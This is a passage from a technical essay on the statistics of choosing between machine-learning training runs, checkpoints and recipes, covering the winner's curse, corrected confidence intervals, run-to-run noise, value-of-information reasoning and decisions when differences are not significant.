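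The checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the most accurate, even without noise, so more data would not necessarily have fixed this. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), three variants of a model all reached their lowest loss near step 600, but two were most accurate on the tasks at the final checkpoint, step 1,396. Choosing by loss can fail even when loss correlates strongly with the true error. *A posteriori error estimates for fully coupled McKean-Vlasov FBSDEs with jumps* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve random equations, found correlations of about 0.95 or more across checkpoints, yet the checkpoint with the lowest loss could still be a poor one. Such a correlation may mostly reflect the improvement from early to late training, while the choice is usually among late checkpoints.

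A developer with only a few test items can check how stable the choice is by repeatedly splitting the items in half at random. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does this with eight checkpoints and 100 prompts. For each of 200 splits, it picks the best checkpoint on one half and records that checkpoint's score on the other. It then reports on the checkpoint that won most often. If the wins are scattered over many training steps, the developer can't use the data to tell those checkpoints apart.

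### Fresh questions

The simplest way to remove the winner's curse is to choose the run using one set of questions and measure its lead on another. In the four-run example, the developer would pick the winner on the first 1,000 questions, score all four runs on 1,000 new ones, and report the winner's lead there. This lead is unbiased, but it has a standard error of 0.6 points, about as large as the bias in the lead on the first set.

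A developer without new questions can split the old ones, but then has less information for choosing a run. If they choose using 500 questions, the expected true lead of the chosen run falls from 0.30 to 0.23 points. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) found a similar loss in simulations based on a trial of job training at 13 sites. Choosing a site using half the data lowered the true benefit of the chosen site by 26 percent.

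Fresh scoring requires an unbiased score and new questions of the same kind, none of them used in any earlier choice. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the placement of refugees in cities, using data in which no method could beat random placement. A predictive model still estimated employment gains of around 60 percent. Splitting the data does not prevent such errors, because the estimates can be biased toward the chosen placements on both halves. Accuracy on questions with known answers avoids this problem. It could still arise when another model grades the answers, since new questions do not correct a grader that overrates one candidate's style.

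### Shrinkage

Multiplying the lead by h² uses every question for both the choice and the estimate, and if τ is right, it is more precise than using fresh questions. With a true spread of 0.5, the remaining uncertainty in the winner's lead has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. But the result depends on τ, and a handful of runs gives only a very rough estimate of it. Andrews and colleagues consider even 13 sites too few to learn the distribution of true effects.

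The shape of the distribution also matters. In a second application, to neighborhoods in 50 urban areas, Andrews and colleagues estimated a normal distribution from a large amount of data, but the true effects did not quite fit it. In their simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true value between 1 percent and just over 80 percent of the time, depending on the area. Fine-tuning runs that either succeed or fail, like those of the Greek-language model, would fit a normal distribution even less well, and shrinkage would pull the estimate for a successful run toward an average that no run has.

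### Corrected intervals for winners

A third remedy adjusts the winner's confidence interval to account for choosing the winner by its score. It makes no assumption about how the true performances are distributed. Without this adjustment, if none of the 13 job-training sites had any effect, the best site's 95 percent interval would contain its true effect less than 75 percent of the time.

The conditional method of Andrews and colleagues accounts for the fact that the winner must have scored above the runner-up. For any assumed true value, they discard the part of the bell curve of possible scores that lies below the runner-up's score. They then find the true value that makes the winner's actual score the median of what is left. If the winner is far ahead, this removes almost nothing and the estimate stays close to the actual score. If the two scores are close, the estimate can be much lower.

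The projection method widens the interval enough to cover all the candidates at once. A hybrid method applies the conditional correction but limits how wide the interval can get. All three methods assume that the errors are roughly normal and that their sizes and correlations between candidates are known.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduces the "zoom correction," which requires only a limit on how often each candidate's error exceeds a given size. The errors may depend on one another in any way. The correction starts with an interval wide enough for all candidates and narrows it as the weaker ones are ruled out.

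The table gives 95 percent intervals for the best of four runs, in points below and above its score. The intervals include only the error that each run does not share with the others, which is 0.7 points. An interval for the absolute score would also have to include the shared error.

| Method | Run D, 2.8 points ahead of the runner-up | A winner 0.2 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1.4 to +1.4 | −1.4 to +1.4 |
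| Conditional | −1.4 to +1.4 | −9.3 to +1.1 |
| Projection | −1.8 to +1.8 | −1.8 to +1.8 |
| Hybrid | −1.4 to +1.4 | −2.3 to +1.2 |
| Zoom, simple version | −1.8 to +1.8 | −1.8 to +1.8 |

The conditional interval is nearly useless when the top runs score almost the same, so Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid unless someone needs a guarantee for one named winner. The simple zoom correction helps little with so few candidates. The weakest run would have to trail by more than 7 points for the correction's lower end to improve on that of an interval covering all four.

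For run D, the hybrid leaves the score almost unchanged, while shrinkage with an assumed true spread of 0.5 cuts the run's lead from 2.5 to 0.8 points. The two results differ only because of the assumed spread. So large a discount is justified only if the developer has good evidence that runs of this recipe rarely differ by more than a point.

Even a clear winner can disappoint when it is copied. In the job-training trial, the best site, San Jose, raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, and the hybrid and conditional corrections changed that estimate by at most $3. But when the US Department of Labor copied the program at 12 other sites, earnings there were $1,135 lower than without it, a difference within the range of chance. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse cannot explain the failure, and that the San Jose site probably had strengths the copies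 lacked, such as close ties to local employers. A developer who retrains a winning recipe can be similarly disappointed, because the run effect does not carry over to the new run.

Zrnic and Fithian's method also gives a list of candidates that contains the truly best one with 95 percent confidence. The list includes every run whose score is within twice the lower half-width of the winner's interval, here 3.5 points. That rules out run A but keeps runs B, C and D.

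## What a comparison of one to five runs can establish

The corrected intervals for a winner apply to finished models, but a comparison of two recipes must also allow for luck in training. The standard deviation of measured scores among runs of one recipe shows how much this luck matters, provided all the runs answer the same questions. With one to five runs per recipe, a test can confirm a difference of several standard deviations but usually misses a difference of one.

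### The limits in numbers

Suppose a developer trains recipe X three times and recipe Y three times, and every run of Y beats every run of X. A permutation test calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the recipes did not differ. Any three of the six scores would then be equally likely to belong to Y. There are 20 ways to pick three scores out of six, and only one gives Y the top three, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If the developer would have counted every run of X beating every run of Y as equally strong evidence of a difference, the p-value doubles to 0.10. With three runs of each recipe, these are the lowest p-values the one-sided and two-sided tests can give, however large the gap in scores.

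A t-interval also uses the size of the gap, but it assumes that the scores are roughly normal and that both recipes have the same spread. Its half-width is t · s · √(2/n), where n is the number of runs per recipe, s is the estimated spread and t is a multiplier that allows for the error in s. With three runs per recipe, t is 2.78, so the interval extends about 2.3 times s on either side of the measured difference.

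| Runs per recipe | Lowest two-sided permutation p-value | Half-width of 95% t-interval, in spreads | Chance that a true gap of one spread comes out reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | No interval | 24% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 4.3 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 16 | Below 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.2% |

The last column follows from the normal distribution. The gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 times the spread, so a true gap of one spread is only 0.71 standard deviations above zero, and the measured gap falls below zero by chance 24 percent of the time.

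Confirming a difference between two recipes takes far more runs than ranking them correctly. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of one standard deviation between runs, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a developer needs about 16 runs of each recipe (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²). With three runs of each, the developer would detect that gap only about 16 percent of the time, and with five, about 29 percent. Three runs of each give an 80 percent chance of detection only if the true gap is about three standard deviations. The developer may still have good reason to choose the recipe that scored higher, since that choice doesn't require a significant result.

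Comparisons with unequal numbers of runs can also mislead. In the earlier example where only run D used a new data filter, the 95 percent t-interval for the filter's effect runs from 0.3 to 6.4 points, with a p-value of 0.04. The permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.25, because run D would come first one time in four by chance alone. The filter had no effect, and the t-interval is narrow only because runs A, B and C happened to score close together, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Even when its assumptions hold, a t-test at the 5 percent level will find an effect one time in 20 when there is none.

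Three runs are enough to rank two methods when the spread between runs is small compared with the difference between the methods. Hu and colleagues compared Muon, an optimizer for language models, with a variant that trains the length and direction of each row of weights separately. At 1.3 billion parameters, the variant's loss was lower by 0.0128, plus or minus 0.0015. The spread depends heavily on the test text, though. At 360 million parameters, three seeds of the variant differed by about 0.0015 on web text like the training data, but by 0.059 to 0.106 on code, mathematics and scientific papers. Most intervals for those texts were wider than plus or minus 0.080, too wide to rank the methods.

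A comparison that finds no clear difference can still limit how large the difference might be. When Hu and colleagues also forced rows to be at right angles within blocks of eight, the interval for the change in loss after their shortest training budget was −4.9 to +6.5 thousandths, which is wide enough to include a useful improvement. After nearly four times as much training, the interval was −0.3 to +2.5 thousandths, which allows for almost no improvement.

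### Borrowing the spread from earlier runs

Much of the width of these intervals comes from not knowing the spread. If the developer knew it exactly, the multiplier for three runs of each recipe would fall from 2.78 to 1.96, and the half-width would fall from 2.3 to 1.6 spreads. One run of each recipe would then be enough to give an interval, with a half-width of 2.8 spreads.

Earlier runs can provide a good estimate of the spread between seeds. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each of 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. Pooling the variation among each dataset's three runs would give a multiplier of 2.01, almost as small as if the spread were known.

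Pooling assumes that every recipe has the same spread, but the evidence is against that. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation between runs reached 2 accuracy points for some of their datasets. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (Huang, 2026) reports on three kinds of image classifier trained 50 times each on three datasets. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the smallest spread of the three on CIFAR-10, at 0.13 points, and the largest on Tiny-ImageNet, at 0.69. If the true spread is twice the borrowed one, a supposed 95 percent interval contains the true difference only about 67 percent of the time. A developer should therefore borrow the spread from runs as close as possible to the new ones in recipe, size, training stage and test.

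### Pairing runs by seed

Another way to reduce noise is to give both recipes the same seeds and compare the runs pair by pair. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, writes the variance of the average difference over n pairs as

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the two spreads and ρ is the correlation between the scores of runs that share a seed. Pairing helps if ρ is positive, has no effect if ρ is zero, and hurts if ρ is negative.

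Sharma's evidence comes from an economic simulator in which a government learns tax policy for 100 households, with or without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlation between results with and without the basic income ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's goal and the outcome measured. In one comparison, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The ordinary interval for this change was −0.097 to +0.018, and the paired interval was −0.052 to −0.027. Sharma suggests that the seed influences which of a few tax regimes the government learns, and that adding a basic income rarely changes the regime.

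Pairing runs by seed may not help in language-model training. The experiments with a single altered bit suggest that two recipes that share a seed can soon diverge as much as two runs with different seeds. In the losses that Hu and colleagues list for each seed, pairing narrows the interval in one comparison from about ±1.5 to ±0.9 thousandths. In another, it widens the interval from about ±2.7 to ±5.7 thousandths, because the seed that gave one method its worst run gave the other its best. Three pairs are far too few to tell whether results from the same seed are really correlated.

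Pairing also has a statistical drawback. With three pairs, the developer estimates the spread from three differences instead of six scores, and the multiplier rises from 2.78 to 4.30. If the two spreads are equal, the paired interval is narrower only when the correlation exceeds roughly 0.6 with three pairs, or about 0.3 with five. The permutation test is also limited, because three pairs allow only eight patterns of wins and losses, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25. A cautious developer can share seeds but analyze the runs as independent, which only makes the interval wider than necessary if the correlation is zero or positive. The developer should choose the analysis before seeing the scores, because picking the narrower interval afterwards makes false alarms more likely.

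### The same questions and one chosen metric

Comparing models question by question is safer than pairing by seed. The developer only needs to keep each model's individual answers, and the same questions are usually hard for different models. But this method removes only evaluation error, not the variation between training runs. In the four-run example, evaluation error alone gives the gap between two models a standard error of 1 point. If true performance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that variation contributes a standard error of 0.7 points, and the combined standard error is 1.2 points. With unlimited questions, it would still be 0.7 points.

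Choosing the metric in advance keeps the false-alarm rate at its stated level. If a developer compares two equal recipes on ten independent benchmarks and reports any significant difference, the chance of a false alarm is 40 percent instead of 5. Hu and colleagues made 36 comparisons on other kinds of text after their shortest training budget, and Muon beat their method on mathematical text by 0.087, plus or minus 0.083. Among 36 such intervals, one or two would exclude zero by chance even if all the methods performed equally, and they treat the result as unproven.

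The checkpoint also needs to be chosen in advance. Huang decided before the analysis to use accuracy at the end of training, so no run could benefit from a chance peak earlier on.

### Using training logs to reduce noise

Every run leaves a log of figures such as the loss at each stage. If runs with a low early loss tend to finish with high accuracy, part of the scatter in final accuracy is predictable, and subtracting that part leaves less noise. For each run, Huang computes

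adjusted score = score − θ · (X − average X)

where X is a figure from the log and θ is the slope that relates it to the final score. If X and the score have correlation ρ, the adjustment can lower the variance by a share of at most ρ².

Huang estimates θ separately for each type of model. One model may have a lower early loss because it is better, and a shared adjustment would then subtract part of the difference the developer wants to measure. With separate estimates, the reported difference stays the same and only its interval changes.

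Before comparing the candidate figures, Huang chose X to be the loss on held-out images one third of the way through training. With 50 runs per model, the adjustment narrowed the interval in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9 to 8.8 percent. In the best case, the half-width fell from 0.158 to 0.144 points. With 10 runs per model, all nine intervals widened, by up to 12.4 percent, because errors in estimating θ outweighed the benefit. None of these comparisons really needed the adjustment. Three runs of each model would normally have been enough to confirm even the smallest gap, which was 1 point between two models with spreads of 0.14 and 0.23.

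Huang also tried to choose X automatically from the 672 to 1,719 figures in each log. In each round, a program picked the figure that best predicted final accuracy on 40 runs and applied it to the other 10. This increased the variance in six of nine cases, by up to 41 percent. However, when Huang searched all 50 runs in hindsight, every case had at least one figure that lowered the variance, by 12 to 44 percent.

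The automatic choice failed because of a winner's curse among the log figures. With 40 runs and 700 independent figures unrelated to accuracy, the best figure would appear to explain about a quarter of the variance by luck alone. Real log figures overlap, so luck would produce somewhat less. But the best early validation figures for one of Huang's architectures actually explained only 23 to 30 percent, so a search over 40 runs could easily pick a lucky figure over a useful one. The search worked for ConvNeXt-Tiny, where a few figures were strongly related to accuracy. Huang also combined each group of related figures into one weighted sum, without using final accuracy. This lowered the variance in six of nine cases, though barely in one of them.

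A developer with one to five runs can't use this method. Huang's rule of thumb is that X must explain more than 1/n of the variance when θ is estimated from n runs. With four runs the threshold is 25 percent, and the failures at 10 runs suggest that the true threshold is higher.

### Small trials before a large run

Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small trial runs predict which training data will be best for a large model. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models ranked the two in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over the three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs ranked in the same order, and random guessing would give 50 percent.

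With one run per dataset at 150 million parameters, decision accuracy was about 80 percent on the average score across ten multiple-choice tests. Each run takes roughly 2 percent of the computation of a run at 1 billion parameters. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none did better for the same computation.

The 80 percent covers easy pairs as well as hard ones, so a developer choosing between two similar datasets should expect a lower figure. The large models can also rank a pair wrongly by chance. If runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.6 points, so when the small and large models disagree, the small ones may sometimes be right.

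Sixteen repeated runs on each of two datasets at 150 million parameters would together use about 70 percent as much compute as one large run. They would show fairly reliably which dataset is better at that size, but the order could still change at the larger size.

Small models predict how large models will rank much better on some benchmarks than on others. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, even very small models gave reliable rankings. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than chance until Magnusson and colleagues used partly trained copies of the large models.

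Heineman and colleagues explain such differences by how far apart different models score, compared with how much one model's score fluctuates. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

across models trained with similar amounts of computation, and

noise = standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores / their average

Across benchmarks, the small models' signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, which accounts for 63 percent of the variation. An appendix table gives 57 percent for the same definition of signal. Signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors. The ratio is useful for choosing benchmarks, but it gives little information about a particular pair of recipes. Signal depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so adding one very bad dataset would raise it without making two good datasets any easier to tell apart.

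Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with bits per byte was the most effective of the three remedies that Heineman and colleagues tried. Bits per byte measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. When they used the ranking of models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion, the change raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 77.0 to 83.7 percent. On Minerva MATH, a set of problems that small models almost never solve, decision accuracy rose from 51 to 90 percent.

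Heineman and colleagues' definition uses the same metric for small and large models, so these gains concern the large models' bits per byte and not necessarily their accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues offer more direct evidence about accuracy, because they always used it to rank the large models on the multiple-choice tests. Using answer probabilities from the small models, they correctly predicted which of two large models would be more accurate for more than 80 percent of pairs on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, with 0.01 percent of the large models' computation. But they varied only the training data, and Allen-Zhu's warning about judging architectures by loss may also apply to answer probabilities.

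The other two remedies helped less. Keeping only the 16 sections of MMLU with the highest signal-to-noise ratio raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, even though it shortened the test. Many of the noisiest sections contained a lot of mislabeled questions. Averaging the scores of each model's last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9 to 71.3 percent, this time with models of 60 million parameters as the guide. Heineman and colleagues write that averaging helped on all but two tasks, but their table shows small declines on five.

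### Late checkpoints as a substitute for seeds

Heineman and colleagues measure noise between late checkpoints of one run instead of between separate runs, because this requires no extra training. To check the substitute, they trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. A developer can therefore use late checkpoints to find out which benchmarks are noisy.

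This correlation does not show that the two kinds of noise are equal in size, because it would be just as high if one were always five times the other. On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter run spanned 1.7 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 if the scores are normally distributed. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points between seeds at the same size. The two figures come from different experiments, and 2 points is the upper end, but an error bar based on late checkpoints could be several times too narrow.

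Late checkpoints of one run share their initial weights, nearly all their training and the effects of any chance event early in training. If a run learns, for example, to answer "unknown" too often, every late checkpoint will do the same, and their scores can be steady but far from those of other runs. Using late checkpoints in place of separate runs is safer when runs with the same setup have nearly the same true performance, as in Jordan's longer image-classification runs. Even then, neighboring checkpoints share many of their errors, so they can understate the noise.

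A developer can use the noise between late checkpoints to estimate the spread between runs. This requires training one recipe with several seeds and dividing the standard deviation between runs by the standard deviation between late checkpoints. Multiplying a new recipe's checkpoint noise by this ratio gives a rough estimate of its spread between runs, if the ratio is similar for both recipes. Averaging twenty late checkpoints gives a steadier score for a run, but the average still counts as one run in any test of the recipe.

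## Choosing when the difference is not significant

With one to five runs per recipe, most comparisons show no significant difference, but the developer still has to keep one of the candidates. A significance test measures how surprising the lead would be if the candidates were equally good, in which case it wouldn't matter which one the developer kept. The choice therefore depends on which candidate is probably better and how serious a mistake would be.

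### What waiting for significance costs

Doctors have the same problem when they choose between treatments. Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, discuss an early trial of a pair of antiviral drugs. Of the 99 patients who received the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received standard care alone. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in death rates ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to 5.7 points higher. The investigators reported no benefit because the estimated effects were not statistically significant. Manski and Tetenov reply that a doctor could reasonably read the result as weak evidence for the drugs.

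The much larger Recovery trial later found that these drugs did not reduce deaths, so the weak evidence was misleading. Any rule will sometimes fail, so Manski and Tetenov judge a rule by its expected loss, which is the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by how much worse the outcome is.

Suppose the true death rate is 25 percent under standard care and 20 percent under a new drug. In a trial of this size, a doctor who adopts the drug only if the difference is significant will miss it 86.8 percent of the time, which means an expected 4.3 extra deaths per 100 patients. A doctor who picks the treatment with fewer deaths will miss it 21.2 percent of the time, for an expected 1.1 extra deaths. Waiting for significance is better if the new drug is worse. If its true death rate is 30 percent, the first doctor adopts it in 0.3 percent of trials and the second in about 21 percent.

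But with 100 patients per group, the simple rule's expected loss is at most 1.2 deaths per 100 patients, whatever the true death rates. The significance rule's expected loss can reach 7.1, and it needs about 4,000 patients per group to match the simple rule with 100.

The same calculation works for two models if the errors in their scores are roughly normal. A developer who picks the model with the higher score has an expected loss of at most 0.17 standard errors of the gap. The loss is largest when the true gap is about 0.75 standard errors, since smaller gaps matter less and chance is less likely to reverse larger ones. A developer who keeps the incumbent (the model already in use) until a challenger is significantly better has an expected loss of up to 1.03 standard errors.

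For two recipes, the worst case under the simple rule is 0.24 run-to-run standard deviations with one run of each, 0.14 with three and 0.06 with 16. Going from three runs to the 16 that a reliable significance test needs lowers the worst case by only 0.08 standard deviations. These limits don't hold for fine-tuning runs that sometimes fail outright, because their scores are far from normally distributed.

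### The case for ignoring the p-value

*The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) argues that a health service has to fund one of the available treatments, so it should fund the one with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant (summarized in the blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, 2020). The argument assumes that the service can't postpone the decision, a mistake is equally harmful in either direction, and it doesn't matter which treatment is current practice. *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies* (Griffin, 2010) adds that the chosen treatment may turn out to be the wrong one, but any other choice has a lower expected value.

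Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give the example of a statistician who has to catch a train. One bus reaches the station in time on 70 percent of trips and another on 67 percent, and the difference has a p-value of 0.6. The statistician has to take one of them and has no other reason to prefer either, so they should take the first.

For a developer, the rule is to keep the candidate with the highest expected performance. This is usually the one with the highest score, but shrinkage can change the order when some candidates answered far fewer questions than others.

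### A lead of one point

Suppose run E scores 1 point above run F on a 1,000-question test, and the gap has a standard error of 1 point, as in the four-run example. The two-sided p-value is 0.32. Before the test, the developer had no reason to favor either run and thought the true gap had a standard deviation of 1 point. The reliability of the measured gap is therefore one half, so the expected true gap is m = 0.5 points. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of s = √0.5, or about 0.71 points.

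The chance that run F is actually better is the chance that a normal variable with this average and standard deviation falls below zero, which is 24 percent. In those cases run E is worse by 0.42 points on average, so the expected loss from keeping run E is 0.24 × 0.42, or 0.10 points. The general formula is

expected loss = s · φ(m/s) − m · Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−m/s) is the chance of a wrong choice. Keeping run F instead would have an expected loss of 0.60 points, and tossing a coin 0.35.

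The developer's prior guess about the gap has little effect on the expected loss here. If the standard deviation of that guess were 0.5 points instead of 1, the chance of a wrong choice would rise to 33 percent, but the expected loss would still be 0.10 because the mistakes would be smaller. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of a wrong choice would be 19 percent and the expected loss 0.09.

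### Switching costs and trusted incumbents

Now suppose run F is already in use. Replacing it costs money, because the developer has to repeat safety checks and adjust the software built around the old model. The developer should switch only if the expected gain of 0.5 points is worth more than the cost of switching.

A significance threshold is a poor substitute for this calculation. In the example, run E would need a lead of 1.96 points to be significant, which corresponds to an expected true gap of 0.98 points. Requiring significance therefore amounts to assuming that switching is worthwhile only if the expected gain is about a full point of accuracy. On a test with 4,000 questions, that minimum gain would fall to 0.78 points, even though the length of the test doesn't affect how large a gain is needed to justify switching.

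Switching costs also make it more valuable to wait. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies*, argue that a health service should sometimes limit a treatment to research studies even if it expects the treatment to be worth its price. This applies when approval commits money that the service can't recover if later evidence is unfavorable.

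If the burden of switching to run E is equivalent to losing 0.4 points, switching now has an expected net gain of 0.10 points. Testing both models on 1,000 new questions first, and switching only if the expected gap still exceeds 0.4 points, raises the expected net gain to 0.22. Without that burden, the same test would add only 0.02 points. These figures apply only if run F can stay in use during the test and the delay does little harm.

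Evidence from outside the test may also favor the incumbent. Berman and colleagues describe companies that have already optimized their default version, so most challengers bring no improvement. A developer in that position should start with a prior that favors the incumbent. Suppose past challengers were on average 1 point worse than the incumbent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a new challenger then measures 1 point better, with a standard error of 1 point, the expected true gap is zero.

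Manski and Tetenov accept that deferring to standard care can be reasonable when doctors know that it works well. They reject deferring to early COVID-19 treatment, which doctors had improvised in an emergency. Likewise, a team can reasonably favor a model because it has worked well for months, but not merely because it finished training first.

### Unequal harms and public claims

The rule needs a score that includes everything the developer cares about. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, gives the example of warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes but can cause serious bleeding. Trials usually treat stroke as the main outcome and bleeding as a secondary one. Manski recommends giving each combination of outcomes a value and weighting it by its probability. If run E is more accurate than run F but fails more often to return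 an answer in the required format, the developer can combine accuracy and format failures into one score in the same way. Hidden misbehavior is harder to include, because one missed failure can outweigh any plausible gain in accuracy.

A developer can keep run E without concluding that it is better. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues more generally that a decision maker can act sensibly without accepting one hypothesis and rejecting the others. But readers of a published claim may use it for other decisions, such as whether to adopt the recipe, so they need an estimate of the lead and its uncertainty.

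Published estimates are often unreliable. Bastani and colleagues reviewed 55 papers reporting gains from data-driven decisions, all from one management journal. All but two relied on the kind of estimate that produced large false gains in the refugee simulation. When two candidates are close, Berman and colleagues recommend cross-fitting to estimate the winner's performance. For a benchmark, this means picking a winner on each half of the questions, scoring it on the other half and averaging the two results.

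Vickers and colleagues note that a researcher testing a hypothesis can leave the question open and ask for more data. Similarly, a developer can keep run E today and leave open why it scored higher until there is more data.

### What more evidence is worth

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of new information as the expected loss before it arrives minus the expected loss afterwards. Perfect information would remove the loss, so for runs E and F it is worth 0.10 points, and no further test of the two can be worth more. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses this limit as a stopping rule for medical trials. If even perfect information would be worth less than its cost, researchers can stop without calculating the value of a realistic sample.

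The calculation changes if E and F are single runs of two different recipes and the developer plans to retrain the better one. Suppose the prior standard deviation of 1 point now describes the gap between the recipes' average performances, and the true run-to-run spread is 0.5 points. Luck in training then adds to the noise, so the expected gap between the recipes falls to 0.4 points, the chance of a wrong choice rises to 30 percent, and the expected loss is 0.15 points.

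The table shows what further steps are worth in each case, in points of accuracy.

| Next step | Choosing a finished model | Choosing a recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more questions | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4,000 more questions | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Unlimited questions | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| A third candidate run | 0.10 | Not applicable |
| One more run of each recipe | Not applicable | 0.04 |
| Unlimited runs and questions | Not applicable | 0.15 |

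To compare these values with a price, the developer must decide what a point of accuracy is worth. If a point is worth $1 million over the model's life, 1,000 more questions are worth about $22,000 in the first case, and no amount of testing is worth more than $100,000.

When the developer is choosing a recipe, even unlimited testing of the two existing models removes less than half of the expected loss, because the rest comes from luck in training. New runs reduce the loss from luck, but they are expensive, and here one more run of each recipe is less valuable than 4,000 more test questions. The extra runs would be more valuable than the questions if results varied more from run to run or if the existing test were already longer.

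When the developer is choosing a finished model, a third run may produce one better than both existing models, which further testing can't do. The table's value for a third run assumes a test of 1,000 questions and a recipe whose average score is midway between those of E and F. That value equals the value of knowing for certain which of the first two models is better, but obtaining it requires a full training run.

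A developer without a usable prior can decide how large a test to run from the largest expected loss they will accept. Manski describes a reanalysis of a melanoma trial with 1,939 patients. The trial's planners had accepted a 17 percent chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which is an expected loss of 0.85 points. 488 patients would have been enough to choose between the treatments with an expected loss no larger than that. For two models like E and F, keeping the worst-case expected loss below 0.1 points requires about 2,900 questions.

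### Spending a small extra budget

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics for finding the best of several options. In a method Robert Bechhofer published in 1954, the developer first sets the smallest lead that matters. Smaller leads fall in the indifference zone, where the developer doesn't mind picking the wrong candidate. The developer then collects enough data to pick the best candidate with a chosen probability whenever its lead is outside that zone.

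With an indifference zone of 1 point, two models like E and F need about 1,600 questions each for a 90 percent chance of picking the better one. Four such models need about 3,000 each. A significance test with a 90 percent chance of detecting a 1-point gap between two models would need about 10,500. The same reasoning applies to runs when the developer is choosing a recipe. If two recipes differ by one run-to-run standard deviation, four runs of each give a more than 90 percent chance of picking the better one.

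This method tests every candidate equally. Methods for best-arm identification, named after the arms of slot machines, instead give more questions to the candidates that may still be the best. A simple one is successive halving. For example, a developer might have eight finished models and be able to collect 24,000 answers in total. Each model first answers 1,000 questions, and the developer drops the worse half. The remaining four answer 2,000 more each, and the best two of those answer another 4,000 each. Each finalist has then answered 7,000 questions, instead of the 3,000 it would have answered under an even split. This reduces the standard error of the gap between the finalists from 0.58 points to 0.38.

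Developers also use successive halving to save on training. They train every candidate for a short time, drop the worse half and continue with the rest. This is riskier, because further training changes a model, while asking it more questions only measures it more precisely. An early cut can remove a recipe that learns slowly but would have finished ahead. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, for example, the training method POET was ahead of a standard optimizer at first but behind it in longer training.

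More test questions at the time of the cut would not help, since the slow recipe really is worse at that point. A developer can use earlier complete runs to check how well scores at the planned cut predict final scores, and postpone the first cut if the predictions are poor. Comparisons are especially misleading when one recipe has already reduced its step size and another hasn't, because loss often falls quickly during that reduction.

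### Keeping two, breaking ties and averaging weights

Storing a second set of weights costs little, and it lets the developer switch to the runner-up if it proves better in use. The developer can also split users between the two models. Sending everyone to run E minimizes the average loss, so a developer who cares only about that has no reason to split them.

But Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, show that splitting users between runs can be optimal for someone who considers a loss twice as large more than twice as bad. If the developer minimizes the average squared loss, the best split in the example sends about 91 percent of users to run E and 9 percent to run F. This calculation leaves out the costs of running two models.

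A near-tie is also a good reason to decide on price or speed. If run F is cheaper to operate and the savings are worth more than the expected half point of accuracy, the developer should keep run F. The savings need to outweigh only the expected gap, which is half of run E's measured lead.

The developer may also be able to combine the candidates into one model by averaging each weight across them. The combined model takes no more compute to run than a single candidate, whereas pooling predictions, as Kim and colleagues did with five models, requires running all of them for every answer.

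Averaging weights requires models with the same architecture, and usually a shared starting point. It often works for late checkpoints of one run, or for models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint without moving far from it. It usually fails for models trained from different random weights, even if they perform equally well. For example, one network might use its first internal unit to detect cats and its second to detect dogs, while another does the reverse. Averaging their weights would give two identical units that each respond half to cats and half to dogs.

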